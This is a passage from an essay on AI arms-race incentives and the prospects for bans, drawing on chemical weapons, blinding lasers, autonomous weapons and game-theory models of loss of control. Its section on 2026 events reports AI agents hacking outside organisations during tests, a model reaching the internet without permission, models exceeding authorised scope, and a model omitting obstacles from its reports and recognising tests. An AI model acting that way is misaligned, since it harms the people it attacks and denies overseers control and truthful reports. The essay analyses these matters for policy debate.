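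The record of attacks on rivals' weapons programmes is mixed. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. More recently the United States has attacked Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American or Chinese leader who considered bombing the other country's data centres would be facing a nuclear power.

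Sabotage may also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. It also argues that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other covert interference, only missiles would be left to deter them, and every confrontation would risk nuclear escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack even if nobody had named the policy. But this defence presents MAIM as a way to manage a dangerous situation, which falls well short of a reliable way to counter a lead.

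### How long would it take to use a lead?

Other sceptics doubt that a lead in AI would turn into power quickly enough to be decisive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy only as fast as organisations can change how they work. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their factories.

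Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies a similar idea to great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He finds that countries have risen more by spreading a general-purpose technology widely through their economies than by inventing it first. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States gained more by training large numbers of engineers who could use new machines in many industries. On this view, a country with slightly worse AI could overtake one that had better AI but used it less widely.

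Recent evidence suggests that adoption is slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

Armies have to adapt too. Dumbacher classes AGI with radio and computer networks as an information technology, which can do physical damage only through weapons or infrastructure. She thinks it could surprise a rival only after an army had built it into its capabilities. Ferguson notes that the United States has the world's leading AI companies, but its latest plan is to increase production to 300,000 military drones by 2027, while Ukraine expects to make about ten million in 2026. He blames the lack of large AI-enabled drone forces for America's failure in its war with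 Iran. He thinks AI strongly favours major powers, but he argues that military success depends on factories, battlefield data and organisation as well as on models.

The sceptics' case is strong for economic growth and large conventional forces, but weaker for cyberattacks, which a small team can carry out without reorganising an army. Slow adoption also hurts defenders, who have to get thousands of power companies and hospitals to install better protection. The historical examples all come from technologies that people had to learn to use. AI that could do most intellectual work might help organisations adopt it, although factories would still take time to build.

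Slow adoption gives rivals more time to respond to a lead, though it does not prevent one. Fearon thinks sudden "wonder weapons" are too unlikely to justify an all-out arms race or preventive attacks, but governments may act on their fears anyway. RAND has modelled the race with each state weighing the advantage it expects from being first against the risks it sees. In such a model, a government that believes a lead would be decisive acts the same way whether or not it is right.

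### Compared with the gas mask

| Counter | Price | Reliability | Ready before an attack? | Does it remove the attacker's gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas mask and suit | $500 to $600 per soldier | Nearly complete when worn | Yes, once armies had issued them | Almost all of it |
| Following the leader | Billions of dollars | Good at the present pace | Only if the gap stays small | Most of it |
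| Stealing models | Low | Unknown | Only if the thief has the chips to run them | Some of it, until the next model |
| Defending with AI | High, mainly for replacing old systems | Unproven against much better AI | In part | Some military gains only |
| Threatening sabotage | Low at first, but could lead to war | Likely to delay a project, not stop it | Yes, if the rival notices in time | Postpones it |
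| Nuclear arsenal | Very high, but the main rivals are already paying it | High against invasion, low against smaller attacks | Yes | Only the gain from conquest |

Nothing else in the table combines the mask's low price with its reliability. The mask also threatened nobody, an advantage the table leaves out. An army could issue millions of masks without alarming its enemy. Sabotage and theft, by contrast, are hostile acts, and a country that builds more powerful AI to catch up looks like it is trying to win.

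Allied soldiers had no gas masks at Ypres in April 1915, and they got effective ones only because the Germans could not exploit the surprise of the attack and the war went on. A lead in AI would be decisive only if it left rivals no similar time to develop a defence. The evidence from 2026 does not suggest that a lead would grow that suddenly, but it is too uncertain to rule this out.

The claim that AI has no counter is therefore true only in the sense that no state can buy cheap and nearly complete protection against a rival's lead, as states could against gas. Nuclear powers can probably still deter an invasion, and all the major AI powers can stay close behind the leader at the present pace of progress. Smaller countries without a nuclear ally have fewer options. Even for the major powers, the existing counters leave the leader with much of its gain, especially in cyberattacks and economic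 growth, so governments have good reason to value even a lead that is far from decisive.

A state that gives up gas can still issue masks, and the CWC lets its members prepare defences. But following the leader and defending with AI both require a state to have capable AI of its own, so a state that gave up advanced AI would have to face a cheater with whatever systems the ban still allowed. In the earlier example with invented numbers, this raises *a*, the gain from being the only one to arm, so inspectors would have to catch a larger share of cheaters for the ban to last.

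## Does the risk of losing control make advanced AI less useful to a state?

An advanced AI that a state can't control would be a poor weapon. If a superintelligence acted against its builder's intentions and couldn't be reliably stopped or corrected, the country that won the race to build it might be no better off than its rivals. Several writers conclude that governments would give up superintelligence out of self-interest if they understood this danger. That decision wouldn't depend on the precedent of the chemical ban, so the sceptic could still be right about the lessons of that ban. But large expected gains would no longer be a good reason to think that states will refuse a ban on advanced AI.

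### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They accept the racers' own premises and argue that these make the race self-defeating:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, AI must improve so suddenly that rivals cannot keep up, and it must defeat their nuclear deterrents.
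2. Governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival.
3. China or Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the project before it succeeded.
4. A system able to overpower the world's armies would also threaten its builder, if the builder lost control. The sudden improvement in the first step leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a race draws effort away from that work.
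5. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, which could end American democracy.
6. Each state therefore prefers that nobody build superintelligence, and will race only if it expects a rival to.

Katzke and Futerman claim that the first step makes loss of control both more likely and more harmful, but they take no position on how likely it is.

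The last step turns the race into a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which racing is better only if the other side races too, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table appears to swap these last two numbers, which would contradict the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. This hopeful result depends on assuming that racing alone is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint.

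In a less hopeful example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, despite the danger to humanity. An agreement could change this decision only if it lowered the United States' estimate of the chance that China will build to below 10%, which depends on how much the United States trusts China to comply.

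The argument also works only on governments that accept its first step. Most official documents speak of economic growth and an ordinary military edge, and Katzke and Futerman themselves say the main American aim in 2024 was a general technological lead over China. A government with that aim might still reach superintelligence without deciding to race for it. The case for stopping would then depend on how dangerous the system was, which Katzke and Futerman leave open.

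### If loss of control is almost certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence and that building one would kill everyone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page that accompanies the book, they call AI development "a race to suicide" and say that a government that understood this would want a treaty and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war.

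They concede that some states might gamble if AI had a 95% chance of bringing its builder great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They reject those odds, but accept that some governments may believe them. They propose enforcement, by military force if necessary, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Katzke and Futerman expect much less need for force, since a rational state that trusted its rivals to hold back would have no reason to cheat. Force, like sabotage, would be far more dangerous against a nuclear power.

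If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, their conclusion about self-interest follows. But governments act on what they believe, and an argument that many specialists dispute will convince few of them that disaster is nearly certain.

### Critics of the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect organisations to test a system in less important work before trusting it with anything critical. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the danger seriously but say the best case against a rapid "intelligence explosion" may come from the philosopher David Thorstad and the blogger Tom Reed. If AI improves gradually, its developers have more time to notice a failure and correct it.

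Gradual progress also makes a decisive advantage less likely, so a critic who dismisses loss of control because progress will be gradual should be equally doubtful that winning the race would bring one. Someone who expects AI to improve very fast but remain easy to control has a more consistent reason to race.

Other critics accept that the danger may be real but deny that it would stop a race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, quotes one of them, Hunter Ash. He says a state can own nuclear weapons without using them, and so deter a rival. He argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a state that keeps its promise not to build it has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that a ban makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

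### Adding the danger to the example

We can check Ash's figure by adding loss of control to the earlier example of two unequal rivals, in which the leader has a 70% chance of winning and values the race at +20 and a ban at 0. Now suppose that whoever builds the system loses control of it with probability *r*, which costs each country *D*. The race is then worth

40 × (1 − *r*) − *r* × *D* − 20

The 40 is the leader's average gain if the system stays under control (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100), and the 20 is the expense of racing. Let *D* be 1,000, so that loss of control is ten times as bad as defeat. The leader now prefers the ban to racing if *r* is above about 1.9%.

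But a ban may not be on offer. If the rival is going to build the system whatever happens, the leader's alternative to racing is to stand aside and let the rival win, which is worth

−100 × (1 − *r*) − *r* × *D*

Both expressions contain *r* × *D*, because the leader suffers from the disaster whoever causes it. That term cancels out, so the leader does better by racing as long as 140 × (1 − *r*) is more than 20, which is true when *r* is below about 86%. A leader that saw a 10% chance of disaster would gladly accept a ban it could trust, but would race without one.

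The leader might also cheat by building the system while its rival complies. If we ignore the cost of building, cheating is worth 100 × (1 − *r*) − 1,000 × *r*, which is positive until *r* reaches about 9.1%. If inspectors catch the cheater, both sides return to the race, as in the earlier example.

| Chance of losing control | Value of racing | Value of cheating undetected | Chance of detection needed to stop the leader from cheating |
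|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20 | +100 | Leader refuses the ban |
| 2% | −0.8 | +78 | 99% |
| 5% | −32 | +45 | 58% |
| 10% | −84 | −10 | None |

If the risk of losing control is below 1.9%, the leader wants to race. Between 1.9% and 9.1%, it wants the ban but would break it if inspections were poor. Above 9.1%, it wants to build the system only if it thinks its rival is doing so, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. The risk therefore makes a ban on a very valuable technology much easier to keep than a ban on nuclear weapons, for which inspectors had to catch five cheaters in six.

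The LessWrong post reaches a similar result with a slightly different model. In that model, the point at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma depends on how bad losing control would be relative to the value of winning, but not on how bad defeat would be or who is likelier to win. Ash's threshold of 50% would be correct if losing control were only as bad as winning is good. If human extinction is at stake, most governments should consider losing control much worse than that, so the threshold is lower.

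Ash is still right that a state gains little by stopping on its own. The heads of several AI companies take the danger seriously but keep building AI. The post reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Their behavior fits the example if they expect someone else to build the system anyway.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before both states preferred to pause. They assume that a race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. (In the example above, a 15% chance would remove the temptation to cheat if loss of control was at least 5.7 times as bad as winning was good.) The researchers find that a pause becomes easier if second place is less harmful, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence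 is possible. A race is most likely when the rivals are nearly level. In some cases, the leader pauses but the follower carries on because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited but improving, because experts and the public are taking the danger more seriously. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper also quotes an opponent, the American Enterprise Institute, which warns that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", an objection that does not apply to a mutual ban.

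### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that *r* is the same whoever builds the system. Suppose instead that the leader puts its own chance of losing control at 2% and its rival's at 10%. The chance of disaster is then 10% if the leader stands aside but 4.4% if it races, because it will probably build the system first. With *D* at 1,000, that reduction is worth 56 to the leader, so fear of losing control becomes a reason to race. Each government may well believe that it would be more careful than its rival.

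Racing could also make both sides more careless. Suppose a rival with no competition would take its time and have a 5% chance of losing control. Standing aside is then worth −145 to the leader. If a race would raise that chance above about 16%, the leader does better to stand aside, even though the rival wins. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". The rule that no state should stop alone therefore holds only if stopping does little to slow the others down.

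The size of *D* is also invented. If loss of control were no worse than defeat, the leader would reject a ban until *r* reached 14%. The example also leaves out what a state gains from AI before reaching superintelligence. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for RAND, includes such gains in its model, as Roussel and colleagues note. A ban that stopped these gains would be worth less than 0.

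Finally, the example assumes that a state has a single set of interests. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that a leader might hope superintelligence would save him from ageing and death, which would make him more willing to gamble than his country should be.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations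 during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October and that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. When OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, it said it would keep its most advanced models off the internet during training until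 it had adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

OpenAI also held back a product. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the model it released in September, described a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model had done so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". A good result for one version is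 therefore weak evidence about how its successor will behave.

The delay was short. OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that models at the Critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or carry out a new attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's rules call for a halt to development until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI judged that the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra were enough.

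On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after shelving its predecessor (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to help improve AI systems. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI first built a central system to monitor the model's work inside the company and stop it if necessary. But the safety document published with GPT-6.2 Astra records that the model leaves obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The model also shows more signs of recognising when someone is testing it, which makes good test results harder to trust.

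These incidents are real cases of AI systems acting against their operators' intentions. They are weaker evidence about the disaster in the example, because people stopped the systems each time and the damage was limited. Nobody can calculate *r* for a superintelligence from break-ins by much less capable agents. The incidents still weaken the claim that the danger is purely speculative, especially because OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents.

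For the companies, an AI that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product. They responded by spending time and money on control, then went back to building more capable models. Investors evidently still expected large gains. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November and that Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public.

### Have governments lowered their estimate?

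A government that thought less of AI after these incidents might buy less of it, slow its military use or offer to negotiate a limit on its abilities. Trump's public statements suggest that his government does not think less of it. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", citing a newspaper report from September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. In Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good". He also said "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" means superintelligence).

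The White House accord of September committed the companies to stop their systems from hacking others. Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, although VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Both governments thus seem to have accepted that control is a problem, but neither has concluded that AI is worth less to them. Both steps are meant to make AI safer to use, and a government that planned to give AI up would have little reason to take them.

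Chinese views are harder to judge. Xi has spoken of the risk of losing control, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence. That may reflect fear of the technology, but it may equally reflect China's shortage of chips or its interest in practical uses.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, recommended that the United States and China start by talking to each other about superintelligence. The two countries now have a formal dialogue, but Katzke and Futerman wanted it to lead to ways of verifying that neither side was building superintelligence. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences over AI (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

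Some politicians have changed or hardened their positions. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A ban therefore has some support among elected officials, though Ansari does not speak for the government.

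The example also shows why outsiders can't easily infer a government's beliefs from its conduct. A president who sees a 50% chance of disaster would still race if he was sure that China would build the system anyway. A lack of interest in a mutual ban is better evidence of his beliefs. It suggests that he thinks the danger is very small, doesn't consider disaster much worse than defeat, or doesn't believe any ban would hold. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026, which ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment, fits the first two explanations best, but he wrote it six months before the Hugging Face attack.

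### Compared with gas that blew back

Gas is a precedent for a weapon that harms its user. At Loos, British gas injured British soldiers, and their commanders could see within hours what had happened.

Loss of control of an AI system may take much longer to notice. Anthropic disclosed its incidents about three months after the earliest one. People may also disagree about whether control has been lost, particularly if the system behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten every country, including those that had refused to build one.

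This last difference changes a country's incentive to stop alone. Suppose that losing control still meant a loss of 1,000, but only for the country that built the system, just as gas harms the army that released it when the wind turns. In the example, the leader would then stop once *r* rose above about 14%, even if its rival went ahead. When the loss falls on the whole world, the leader keeps racing until *r* reaches 86%. A shared danger therefore gives each country a strong reason to want an agreement but little reason to stop first.

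Armies did not give up gas even when it endangered their own troops. After Loos they relied more on gas shells and kept using gas until the war ended. In 2026 the AI companies likewise tightened their controls and carried on.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison to superintelligence than chemical weapons are, because an epidemic could spread to the attacker's own people and then around the world. Nixon cited that danger when he renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, but his officials saw little use for them anyway. The same danger did not stop Soviet leaders from pursuing the weapons, which they expected to become valuable.

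## Could states ban only the AI uses they value least?

A government that gave up advanced AI would lose a great deal, or at least expects to. A more modest approach is to ban particular uses that bring states little or that people find especially horrible, and leave general AI unrestricted. Supporters often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, in which states banned one kind of laser weapon before anyone had used it in battle and kept all their other military lasers.

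### The ban on blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. A few states with an interest in such weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) by Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer. That attitude changed in 1995, when two portable weapons came close to mass production. A Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a device that could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army planned to buy about 2,500 rifle-mounted lasers that could blind a person up to a kilometre away.

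At a meeting of government experts that January, the United States was the only country to oppose a ban. Its military lawyers considered it legal to blind soldiers deliberately. Campaigners then published details of the American programmes, and 51 members of Congress signed a letter in favour of a ban. On 1 September William Perry, the defense secretary, announced that the United States would support one, but he also called lasers "absolutely vital to our modern military".

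The protocol that states adopted in Vienna six weeks later kept the vital lasers legal. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and disable optical equipment, even if those lasers sometimes blind someone by accident. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, and the negotiators left out the production ban.

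States seem to have given up little by banning blinding laser weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) concluded from interviews with people in the American programmes that the weapons' military utility was "very limited". Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, so it had a reason to say this, but the record supports it. The United States had spent more than $400 million on the weapons without fully fielding any. It sent two systems to the Gulf War but did not use them.

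Armies also had a substitute in dazzlers, which are lasers that blind people temporarily. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, credits the ban's success partly to this alternative and reports that no member had violated it. But dazzlers are close to the banned weapon. Drollette (2014) notes that a beam bright enough to dazzle someone at 300 metres can permanently damage the eyes at 50.

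Public pressure caused the American reversal, and the lasers' low utility made it easier. Low utility can't explain the timing, because the lasers were no less useful in September than they had been in January. The reversal still meant giving up a weapon the Army was buying. The Army had signed a contract for its first 50 rifle-mounted lasers the day before Perry's announcement, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in October.

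### Nuclear launches and the European Union's prohibitions

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up anything he was known to want. A leader who let a machine make that decision would lose his own power over it, and a software fault could start a nuclear war.

Automating nuclear launch has some value to a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to launch its missiles in that situation, although officers in a bunker reportedly still made the final decision. Russia did not take part in the Lima statement. The statement left the United States and China free to use AI to detect missiles, analyse intelligence and advise commanders, the nuclear tasks where AI is most likely to be useful.

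The European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI practices since February 2025. Companies and public bodies may not use AI to manipulate people in ways that cause serious harm, or to score citizens on their social behaviour and then treat them badly for it. Employers and schools may not use it to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. From 2 December 2026 the law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Governments give up nothing they want by accepting these additions, and nearly everyone finds the material abhorrent.

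Facial recognition by the police was much more contentious. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban its live use in public places. National governments wanted to keep it for some police work, and the final law allows it in searches for missing people, terrorists and suspects in serious crimes. The Act does not apply at all to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its prohibitions are therefore strictest where governments had the least to lose.

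The AI Act is weak evidence about agreements between rivals, though. Banning social scoring at home does not make a government more vulnerable to an enemy that allows it, so the EU did not need other states to ban it too.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are a harder test, because armies expect a lot from them. States have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same treaty to which they added the laser protocol. A draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. (The GGE is the group of government experts that conducted the talks.)

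In September 2026 the experts agreed on a final text. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries supported it. The text describes the weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, and calls for human judgement and control, but it isn't binding. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

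States then had to decide whether to turn the text into a treaty. They explained their positions at a preparatory meeting a week later, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes by machine:

- Russia saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons and no convincing case for new restrictions on them.
- India did not want rules that would impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies.
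- The United States praised the text but wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies.
- China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.
- France said it could support negotiations on a new instrument, but would settle for less.
- Austria wanted negotiations to begin at once. It complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions from the text at the last minute.

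The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on the 21st after all-night talks. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Experts will also recommend whether the accord should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

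The utility explanation largely predicts this. The opponents develop advanced weapons, while most countries that proposed negotiations have little prospect of leading in such weapons. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, but many of them would give up nothing by accepting a treaty.

Ukraine is an exception. LB.ua lists it among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, even though its forces rely heavily on AI to find targets. Ukraine may have expected Russia to block the proposal, so that it could support it without risk. A protocol might also have left most Ukrainian weapons legal. The ICRC, for example, wants to ban only weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban suggests that it would not keep a commitment that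 badly harmed its defense in wartime.

Eleven years before the Geneva conference, Crootof warned that the laser ban was a poor model for these talks. She was responding to Human Rights Watch, which had proposed it as a precedent. Of the dozen traits she listed as favourable to a ban, autonomous weapons had only one, the involvement of campaigning groups. These weapons can react faster than a person and go where a person could not survive, and no existing weapon does the same job. Rosert and Sauer, in *How not to stop the killer robots*, similarly argue that campaigners copied their strategy from the laser and landmine bans without adapting it to autonomous weapons.

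Crootof also thought that the lack of an agreed definition would prevent a ban. That obstacle has shrunk because states now have a common description, and the ICRC considered even a draft of it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The main opponents still resisted binding rules, which suggests that the weapons' expected value was the larger obstacle.

### The call for red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments but gives examples, including AI control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, help with building weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves without permission. By late November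 2026 governments had not agreed on a list.

States value some AI uses much more than others. None wants terrorists to have help with a biological weapon, but many want autonomous weapons and some want mass surveillance. They are therefore much more likely to agree to ban some of these uses than all of them.

| Limit | What states would give up | What they would keep | Result by late November 2026 |
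|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | A weapon of little use | Dazzlers and all other military lasers | Binding ban since 1998 |
| AI decisions to use nuclear weapons | Very little | AI for warning and advice | Political statement by the United States and China |
| EU prohibited practices | Some surveillance and commercial uses | Police exceptions and all military uses | Binding law in the EU |
| Autonomous weapons | Faster weapons that need fewer operators | Weapons under human control | Non-binding text, more talks until 2028 |
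| Red lines | Depends on the list | General AI | No agreement |

Low value predicts most of these results, but the limits that states accepted also tend to be narrower and, except for the nuclear statement, to prohibit things that people find repugnant. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

### What a ban on uses leaves behind

Even if governments accepted all of these limits, they could still build more capable general models, which would be able to do most of what the limits prohibit. A model that writes software for a hospital can also help someone break into a hospital's computer systems. A drone that needs a person to approve each target might need only a software change to attack without approval. A state could therefore follow the approval rule for years and drop it as soon as a war began.

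The CWC faces a similar problem, since members keep their chemical industries. But a state that wants to fight with gas has to make agents, fill munitions and train troops, which takes time and leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Trabucco points out in an essay for the Hoover Institution that algorithms leave few physical traces. To get around this, Lamberth and Scharre suggest limits on computing hardware, or rules about features of autonomous weapons that outsiders can observe, such as size, weight or payload. A size limit could make a forbidden weapon less dangerous, but it would not show whether a person was really in control.

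Lamberth and Scharre also find that armies have generally obeyed complete bans on a weapon better than rules that allow it in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany tried to avoid bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German aircraft bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler began the Blitz, and the restraint collapsed. A rule that allows AI to choose some targets but not others could fail in the same way if an AI misidentified one building.

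The larger problem is that rules about use only constrain people who choose a use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test without anyone at the company choosing to do so, so there was no decision for a ban on using AI to attack other companies to prevent. If the worst danger is a system that its operators can't control, a list of forbidden uses would do little to reduce it. A rule could require developers to prove that a system will not copy itself or resist being shut down, but if nobody could prove this for a very capable system, the rule would amount to a ban on building one.

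### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Supporters of narrow limits can reply that small agreements can lead to broader ones. Officials who have negotiated a small agreement know their counterparts, share a vocabulary and have some evidence of whether the other side keeps its word. Scharre and Lamberth find that successful agreements often build on earlier ones. They think the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible, and that each strategic arms treaty of the Cold War improved the chances of the next.

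The laser protocol also benefited from an existing negotiating process. Governments had called the 1995 conference to amend their rules on landmines, and most were reluctant to spend time on lasers, but Sweden insisted on leaving room for a new protocol. The laser talks succeeded within three weeks, even though the landmine talks broke down.

Chemical weapons are the best example of a narrow ban gradually expanding, from the 1899 ban on gas projectiles to the CWC. But this took 94 years, during which the largest gas war in history was fought, and the last step came only when the strongest armies no longer needed gas. The early agreement may have helped make the later ones possible without being enough to bring them about.

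Other narrow bans did not expand. When states adopted the laser protocol, they declared that they wanted a "total prohibition" of blinding lasers, and those that favoured a production ban hoped to raise it again. More than 30 years later, the protocol still covers only use and transfer. Many colonial powers argued, as Trabucco recounts, that the 1899 ban on expanding bullets applied only to wars between European nations, and so kept the bullets for the wars in which they most wanted to use them.

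The United States and China have only a short record on AI. They pledged in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and extended the pledge in 2026 to major military operations, but neither government has yet shown that it will accept limits on the AI uses it values most.

### Banning superintelligence and keeping narrow AI

Other proposals would instead prohibit the most capable general systems and leave most present uses of AI legal. Nobody would then have a system with the hidden capability.

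The Future of Life Institute published the best-known version, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. It also says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, so people can support it without opposing AI in general. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first of its many thousands of signatories.

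A statement of a few sentences is too short to set out how inspectors would recognise a superintelligence before somebody finished it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to address this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The agreement is meant to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe.

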